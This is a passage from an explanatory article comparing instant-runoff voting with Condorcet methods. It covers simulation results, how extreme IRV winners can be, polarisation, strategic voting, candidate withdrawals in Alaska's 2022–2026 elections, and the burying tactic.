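| Ideal voters | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Imperfect perception | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Random short ballots | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Short ballots by distance | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Perception, abstention and short ballots by distance | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Short ballots account for most of the effect, especially when voters omit the candidates farthest from their own positions. Imperfect perception changed about 55% of the ballots, but the errors went in all directions and mostly cancelled out.

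The gap closes because Condorcet methods start to elect less moderate candidates, while IRV's results barely change. Suppose 46 voters stand at −0.4, 10 at 0 and 44 at 0.4, with one candidate at each point. With complete rankings, the middle candidate beats the left one by 54 to 46 and the right one by 56 to 44. But in three-candidate elections, McCune and colleagues have voters leave out any candidate more than 0.37 away. Each voter then ranks only one candidate, and the middle candidate loses to the left one by 46 to 10. A Condorcet method would now elect the left candidate, as IRV would.

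Real voters may not follow such a cutoff. McCune and colleagues give the example of a voter at −0.5 with candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the cutoff, this voter ranks only the candidate at −0.4, but someone who strongly dislikes the candidate at 0.4 might rank all three to help the one at 0.2. If many voters do this, the results will be closer to those for ideal voters.

The methods also converge less with three candidates. For the more polarised electorates, shortening ballots by distance reduces the average gap only from 16% to 10%, and adding the other two changes leaves it at 10%. In Michigan, all three changes together increase the gap from 16% to 19%. In Alaska's four-candidate elections, they reduce it from 36% to 23%. On average, the difference between the methods largely disappears when four candidates run, but this is not true in every state or with three candidates.

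IRV and the Condorcet method can elect different candidates even when their average distances are similar. In one set of four-candidate elections for Michigan, with three groups of voters and all the changes included, the two methods chose different winners about 35% of the time. IRV more often elected candidates in the middle or slightly to the left, while the Condorcet method more often elected candidates slightly to the right. These differences nearly cancelled out when McCune and colleagues averaged the distances.

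Other rules sometimes did better than both IRV and Condorcet methods. With four candidates, polarised electorates and all three changes, the Borda count came closest to the median voter in 21 states and Bucklin voting in 29. IRV came closest only in Vermont, and Condorcet methods did not come closest in any state. But the simulations assume that voters would leave the same number of candidates unranked under each rule. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect voters to rank more candidates under a Condorcet method, though they acknowledge that only real use could show whether they would.

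### How extreme can an IRV winner be?

Average distances can hide the results that worry people most, such as the election of a candidate near the end of the line. Tomlinson and colleagues found that when voters are spread evenly on a line from 0 to 1, IRV never elects a candidate outside the zone from 1/6 to 5/6 if anyone stands inside it. If every candidate is outside the zone, IRV elects the one nearest the centre, who is also the Condorcet winner. So in this setting, IRV elects candidates from outside the zone exactly as often as a Condorcet method does.

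With three candidates at random positions, the chance that all three are outside the zone is (1/3)³, or 3.7%. Plurality elects someone from outside it 11.3% of the time. Tomlinson and colleagues' formulas for the winner's position give average distances from the centre of 0.141 under IRV and 0.170 under plurality, compared with 0.125 for the Condorcet winner.

The protected zone depends on how voters are distributed. If they gather towards the centre, it leaves out only the positions of the outermost sixth of voters on each side. If they gather towards the ends, the zone widens and eventually disappears. A useful measure is the point on the line that has one-third of voters to its left. The closer this point is to 0, the more polarised the electorate:

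| Point with one-third of voters to its left | What IRV guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 (evenly spread) | A candidate between 1/6 and 5/6 keeps out everyone beyond those points |
| 0.30 | A candidate between 0.10 and 0.90 keeps out everyone beyond those points |
| 0.25 | No protection for moderates |
| 0.20 | Candidates between 0.40 and 0.60 cannot win if rivals stand on both sides of that range |

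These results assume that the two halves of the electorate mirror each other. The second row also assumes that the number of voters falls steadily towards the centre.

In the last row, IRV protects the outer candidates instead of the central ones. Suppose only one candidate remains to the left of 0.40. Any candidate in the central range is at least 0.40 from the left end, so the midpoint between that candidate and the left one is at least 0.20. The left candidate therefore has at least a third of first choices, and by the same reasoning so does the last candidate on the right. The central candidates share at most a third, so IRV eliminates all of them first. A Condorcet method would elect the central candidate nearest the middle.

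Tomlinson and colleagues prove that with up to four candidates and an electorate whose two halves mirror each other, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner on the same ballots, even if the electorate is polarised. This is not guaranteed with five or more candidates.

All these limits assume complete rankings and politics on a single line. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* proves that no protected zone exists when voters are evenly spread over a rectangle, or over a box with more dimensions. For any central region, some set of candidates leads IRV to elect someone outside it even though a candidate stands inside. The proof doesn't establish how often such sets of candidates occur, so they could be rare.

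### When voters or candidates move apart

In *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, Atkinson and Ganz (2023) model elections with one candidate at the median voter's position and one chosen at random from the voters on each side. The median candidate is always the Condorcet winner. But when voters are spread evenly across the political spectrum, the median candidate gets the fewest first choices in two-thirds of these elections, so IRV eliminates that candidate and elects one of the other two.

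A voter on the right prefers the median candidate to the right-hand one if the voter is closer to the median candidate. More extreme voters therefore hurt the median candidate, but more extreme rivals help the median candidate by leaving a larger gap in the middle. Atkinson and Ganz illustrate this with voters evenly spread from −1 to 1, which gives the median candidate an average of 25% of first choices on each side. If half the voters between −0.5 and 0 move farther left than −0.5, the median candidate's average share on the left falls to 15.6%. If half the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move farther right than 0.75, the average share on the right rises to 26.6%, because those voters were already too far out to choose the median candidate and candidates on the right are now more extreme on average.

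Polarisation makes a median candidate more likely to lose if relatively moderate voters become more extreme, but less likely to lose if only voters at the extremes move further out. Atkinson and Ganz argue that the United States is closer to the first case. They cite Pew surveys in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64% in 1994 to 95% in 2017.

### Comparing the models with real ballots

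Among contests without a first-choice majority, the simplest line model and the two random-ballot models make very different mistakes:

| | No Condorcet winner | IRV rejects the Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even line, three random candidates | 0% | 39% |
| Impartial culture | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 14.3% | 7.9% |
| Real American contests | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The line model matches real ballots on cycles much more closely than the random-ballot models do, and Plassmann and Tideman's fitted model is closer still. But the line model greatly exaggerates how often IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner. Short ballots alone don't seem to explain the difference, because IRV and the Condorcet method still elected different winners 35% of the time in the Michigan simulation that included short ballots.

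A more likely explanation is the choice of candidates. Simulations that pick candidates at random give them all an equal chance of being well known, well funded or backed by a party. In many real contests, the third candidate is weak. The 1.1% failure rate would result if about one in 35 contests without a majority resembled the three-candidate line model and IRV never failed in the rest. If one in ten resembled the model, the rate would be about 4%.

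Today's low rate of spoilers therefore poorly predicts the rate in places where three or more strong candidates regularly compete. Miller's estimates for English constituencies show spoilers in more than half of the closest three-way contests. Foley and Maskin add that the American record leaves out centrists who expected to lose and did not run.

Sharper polarisation would probably also lead IRV to reject more compromise candidates, though its effect on the measured failure rate is less certain. McCune and Wilson found that IRV elected the weakest of three candidates, by various measures, usually in no more than 5% of simulated elections. But in some simulations with extremely polarised voters, it elected the candidate with the greatest average distance from voters more than 20% of the time.

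If polarised voters also rank fewer candidates, short ballots will hide many of these defeats. This happens in the 46–10–44 example, where the middle candidate no longer counts as the Condorcet winner.

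## Strategic voting and decisions to run

When researchers recount ballots under another rule, or delete a losing candidate from them, they treat the rankings as voters' real preferences. They also assume that the same candidates would have run and the same people would have voted the same way. But some voters rank a stronger candidate above their favourite, and some candidates withdraw to avoid dividing their side's vote. Either decision can prevent a Condorcet failure, and the ballots won't show that it did.

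### Ranking a compromise candidate first

Under plurality voting, people often abandon a favourite who seems unable to win. IRV gives them less reason to do so, but it doesn't remove the reason entirely. In seven of the 182 American contests, a losing candidate would have won with more first choices from voters who already preferred that candidate to the winner. Graham-Squire and McCune call this a compromise voting failure. Their rate of 3.8% matches the seven contests they list, although one sentence in their study mentions six:

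| Contest | IRV winner | Who could have won | Switches that would have been enough | Still works if every such voter switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | McCarthy | Goings | 14,792 | no |
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Kiss | Montroll | 372 | yes |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | Quan | Kaplan | 2,400 | no |
| Berkeley District 2, 2016 | Davila | Armstrong-Temple | 130 | no |
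| Minneapolis Ward 3, 2017 | Fletcher | Bildsoe | 370 | no |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Gordon | 113 | yes |
| Alaska U.S. House, August 2022 | Peltola | Begich | 2,583 | yes |

Adding San Francisco's District 7 contest of 2020 would make eight, or 4.4%.

These figures count missed opportunities to vote strategically, but they do not show how many people did so, because a strategic ballot with a compromise candidate in first place looks the same as a sincere one. In Alaska, Begich would have won if about one in 13 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had ranked Begich first. Researchers would then have recorded that IRV elected the Condorcet winner and that there was no spoiler.

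### Why coordination is hard

In Pierce County, 27,661 voters ranked Shawn Bunney first, Goings second and Pat McCarthy last among the final three. McCarthy won, but these voters could have elected Goings if between 14,792 and 26,481 of them had ranked Goings first.

If fewer voters had switched, Goings would still have finished third and been eliminated. If more than about 26,500 had switched, Bunney would have finished third instead of McCarthy, and McCarthy would then have beaten Goings. If all 27,661 had switched, McCarthy would have won by about 119,600 votes to 105,100.

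Graham-Squire and McCune describe this range as relatively narrow, but it runs from 53% to 96% of the voters concerned. The upper limit would rarely matter in practice. The lower limit is the obstacle, because more than half of these voters would have had to abandon Bunney, who led on first choices and lost the last round by only 4,054 votes. Most of them could reasonably have hoped that Bunney would win.

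Campaigns face a similar problem when they try to exploit the order of elimination. Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, calculate that Joel Engardio needed 2,192 more first choices to win in San Francisco's District 7. Engardio could also have won if Vilaska Nguyen had gained 798 votes, because Nguyen would then have knocked out Myrna Melgar, the stronger opponent.

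But this plan would have been risky. On the same ballots, another 1,607 votes would have let Nguyen beat Engardio. Engardio's campaign would have had to deliver between 798 and about 1,600 votes to Nguyen without knowing how everyone else would vote.

Deshpande and colleagues found the same pattern in a ranked poll from September 2023 on the Republican presidential primary. If the poll had been exactly right, Ron DeSantis or Vivek Ramaswamy could have overtaken Nikki Haley by adding fewer votes for Chris Christie than they would have needed to add for themselves. With realistic uncertainty, adding votes for Christie could have helped someone else. The researchers prove that adding first-choice votes for oneself is the only way of adding votes that is guaranteed not to backfire.

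### What voters did in Alaska's rerun

Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska's August 2022 election was the only one in their collection where voters might have worked out that they should compromise. The race had only three candidates, and Palin was a polarising national figure. Her supporters could have guessed that Peltola would beat her and that Begich was the better Republican prospect. Even this was far from obvious, since Palin got 48.5% in the last round.

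Voters had much better information when the three candidates met again in November. Palin's supporters now knew that she had lost to Peltola in August, and the ballots showed that Begich would have won. Yet Palin again finished ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that few voters had reacted strategically.

The rerun is useful but imperfect evidence. More people voted in November, so the totals cannot show how many August voters changed their minds. Some of Palin's supporters may have moved to Begich while new voters replaced them. Peltola had also gained enough support to become the Condorcet winner, so Palin's supporters could no longer have defeated her by ranking Begich first. The result suggests that one Condorcet failure did not lead many voters to compromise, but it can't show what they would do after several.

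### Candidates who leave the race

Candidates can coordinate more easily than voters, because one withdrawal changes everyone's ballot. In Alaska, the four candidates who advance from the primary have a short time to drop out. Winger (2026), in *Many Alaska Candidates for Statewide Office Withdraw*, explains that candidates who finished lower take the places of those who withdraw.

Neither Republican withdrew in 2022. In the 2024 House primary, Begich and Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican lieutenant governor, again divided their party's vote. A group linked to the Democrats spent money to help three Republicans reach the general election. Dahlstrom came third, with about 20%, and withdrew within days. In November, Begich beat Peltola by about 2.4 percentage points in the last round.

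Dahlstrom's withdrawal may have decided that election, though nobody can tell from the ballots. If she had stayed in and taken 10% of the November vote, all of it from Begich, and a quarter of her supporters had ranked nobody else, Begich would have lost 2.5 points and the seat. That would have been vote-splitting, caused by voters who didn't use their second choice. It would not have counted as a Condorcet failure on the recorded ballots, because Peltola would have beaten Begich head to head.

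Democrats made a similar decision in the 2026 race for governor. Seventeen tickets ran in the August primary. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins came first with 22.5% and Tom Begich, another Democrat and the uncle of the Republican congressman, came second with 20.8%, according to unofficial totals in Green (2026), *Tom Begich withdraws his campaign and endorses Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins*. Tom Begich then withdrew, and his campaign said the best path to victory was to unite Democratic voters, donors and resources behind one candidate, according to ABC News' *Democrats aim to unite behind one candidate in Alaska governor's race* (2026). Money was also a factor, since the campaign had raised $1.3 million and expected to need millions more.

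Republicans tried and failed to unite behind one candidate. Nick Begich urged them to rally behind Bernadette Wilson, but said he would also rank any other Republican who stayed in. In October, President Trump called on Dave Bronson, the other leading Republican, to drop out. Bronson refused, saying a deal to unite the field behind Wilson had nearly succeeded (Stone 2026, *Bronson will keep campaigning despite Trump’s call to drop out*).

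Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8% of first choices in the November 13 count that Percival reports. He would almost certainly have fallen below half if a second serious Democrat had been on the ballot, and the race would have gone to transfers. Because he had a majority of first choices, he was necessarily the Condorcet winner, and IRV could not have failed to elect him.

Many Alaskans disliked the withdrawals. *Alaskans will decide fate of ranked choice voting system after chaotic end* (Bohrer, 2026) describes some voters who were angry with candidates for dropping out and others who were angry with candidates for staying in. *Democratic withdrawals leave some Alaskans questioning the point of ranked choice voting* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that some asked why anyone needed to withdraw if ranking neutralised spoilers.

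### A spoiler that the removal test cannot find

In Alaska's 2026 U.S. House race, the Democrat Matt Schultz quit and endorsed the independent Bill Hill, but Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a 20-year sentence in federal prison, remained on the ballot. *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler* (Hanson, 2026) noted just after the election that Hafner had 7.3% of first choices, though the party had asked voters not to support him.

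Hafner was not a spoiler by the removal test. Removing him from the ballots leaves the last round between Nick Begich and Hill unchanged, because every ballot in that round already counted for whichever of the two the voter ranked higher. Begich won that round by 7,368 votes.

The test treats a ballot that ranks only Hafner as blank once he is deleted. But some of those voters would have chosen someone else if he had not run. When Hafner was eliminated, 11,504 of his ballots had no usable next choice. If all of those voters had chosen between the two finalists, Hill would have needed 9,437 of them, or 82%, to win. Among Hafner's voters who did choose, 87% preferred Hill.

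At that rate, Hill would have won by about 1,100 votes. The estimate is fragile because Begich would still have won if more than about 13% of the 11,504 voters had skipped the race, and because people who ignored the party's request to support Hill may have liked him less than Hafner's other voters did. But Hafner could plausibly have changed who won, and a recount of the ballots would not show that effect.

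The second Dan Sullivan got far more attention but did not have this effect in the Senate race, which Peltola won with a majority of first choices. Hutchinson (2026) analyzed the cast vote record in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* (FairVote). Of the second Sullivan's 4,829 supporters, 34% ranked Peltola above Senator Sullivan, 23% ranked Senator Sullivan above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. Many of those who preferred Peltola had voted for the Democrat for governor, so they were probably not confused Republicans.

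### Why low failure rates can hide the pressure to withdraw

A Condorcet failure normally requires a strong third candidate, but that candidate's party has a reason to unite behind a single candidate. When a strong third candidate leaves an Alaskan race, a much weaker one often takes the open place on the ballot. The Libertarian Jim McDermott reached the 2026 House ballot this way and finished last. IRV is very unlikely to produce a Condorcet failure in such a contest, so the observed failure rate can be low partly because candidates have already avoided the contests where failure was more likely.

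Nobody knows how many failures this has prevented. Some candidates leave because they have run out of money or expect to lose under any rule, and plurality voting usually gives similar candidates a stronger reason to unite than IRV does. According to Hutchinson, the news outlet Axios found that partisan groups spent more than $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and third-party candidates in over 40 congressional races to take votes from an opponent. The failure rate is still correct for elections as held, but it doesn't measure how IRV would perform if every serious candidate stayed in.

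Instead of dropping out, candidates can stay in the race and ask supporters to rank an ally second. Five candidates for a New York City Council seat in Upper Manhattan endorsed one another when ranked voting was new there. Deshpande and colleagues find that such alliances can improve every member's chances when nobody knows the exact state of the race. Alliances also keep more choices on the ballot, but they depend on voters following the advice.

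Party primaries can remove a Condorcet winner even earlier. Before the 2026 Senate primary in Texas, polls showed Senator John Cornyn losing the Republican nomination to Ken Paxton, but Foley argued in *Condorcet Voting and the Cornyn-Paxton Race* that Cornyn would beat both Paxton and a Democrat among all the state's voters. The Harvard Advanced Leadership Initiative's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy* makes the same argument about Senator Bill Cassidy in Louisiana, whose opponent Julia Letlow had Trump's endorsement.

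These are judgments about likely preferences, since no voters ranked the candidates. But if a primary eliminates such a candidate, a ranked general election will have a different Condorcet winner, and IRV may elect that person without any recorded failure. Foley adds that changing only the primary would not have saved Cornyn. If he were third in first choices, IRV would also eliminate him in a top-four general election.

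### Can ballots cast under IRV test a Condorcet method?

Supporters of IRV also cite changes in behaviour when answering its critics. G. Michael Parsons and FairVote's Rachel Hutchinson argued in a 2025 law review article that it is misleading to compare a rule's real record with the hypothetical record of a rule that has not been tried in public elections. They say that advocates of Condorcet methods make unrealistic assumptions about voters and neglect how parties, candidates and campaigns would adapt. In their view, such methods cannot guarantee the election of a genuine Condorcet winner and might even elect a candidate whom most voters oppose. Sightline suggested in 2017 that the theorists' preferred methods might fail to elect the Condorcet winner more often than IRV does.

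Voters make this possible by burying a strong rival, which means ranking the rival below candidates they like less. Burying is useless under IRV, because a ballot's lower choices are counted only after the higher ones have been eliminated. Under a Condorcet method, it can stop the rival from winning by creating a cycle.

Alaska's August 2022 ballots show how. If at least 18,799 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola, Begich and Palin in that order had swapped the last two, Palin would have beaten Begich head to head. Begich would still have beaten Peltola, and Peltola would still have beaten Palin, so nobody would have been the Condorcet winner. The result would then have depended on the backup rule:

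| Peltola voters who bury Begich | IRV as backup | Minimax, by margin | Baldwin's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Begich | Begich | Begich |
| 20,000 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 23,000 | Peltola | Palin | Palin |
| all 47,407 | Peltola | Palin | Peltola |

Under Baldwin's method, which Foley and Maskin proposed, burying could have succeeded, but it could also have elected Palin, the candidate these voters liked least, who lost to both opponents on the sincere ballots. Parsons and Hutchinson are therefore right that a Condorcet method can elect a candidate most voters oppose. Whether voters would take this risk is unknown, but Palin's supporters did not use a simpler tactic in November 2022, which suggests that many would not.

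Defenders of Condorcet methods can also choose a backup rule that makes burying less useful. The documentation for CIVS, a free online polling service, suggests combining a Condorcet method with IRV where strategic voting is a serious concern, because these combinations appear to resist it better. Burying works in the Alaskan example if enough voters try it, but only because Peltola was already the IRV winner. Burying a Condorcet winner doesn't change the IRV count in the burying voters' favour, so with IRV as the backup it can elect their candidate only where IRV would have done so anyway. Graham-Squire and McCune found only two such contests in 181.

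Foley responds that candidates would adapt for the better under a Condorcet method. Cornyn, for example, would have had less reason to imitate Paxton, because he could have won with broad support from outside his party's base. This is plausible, but as untested as the fears about burying. Parsons and Hutchinson do not reject Condorcet methods outright, but they recommend studying private uses first, then trying the methods in cities before any state adopts them. The thousands of online polls on CIVS are a starting point for such study, though a poll of a few dozen people has no parties or professional campaigns.

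Their objection also applies to the claim that IRV prevents most plurality spoilers, because that claim relies on ballots cast under one rule to judge another. It is weaker against the Condorcet failures themselves. Palin's supporters had no strategic reason to misstate whether they preferred Begich or Peltola, because under IRV those lower rankings could matter only after Palin had lost. Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola is therefore good evidence of what voters wanted in August 2022, even if nobody can be sure that he would have won under a Condorcet method.
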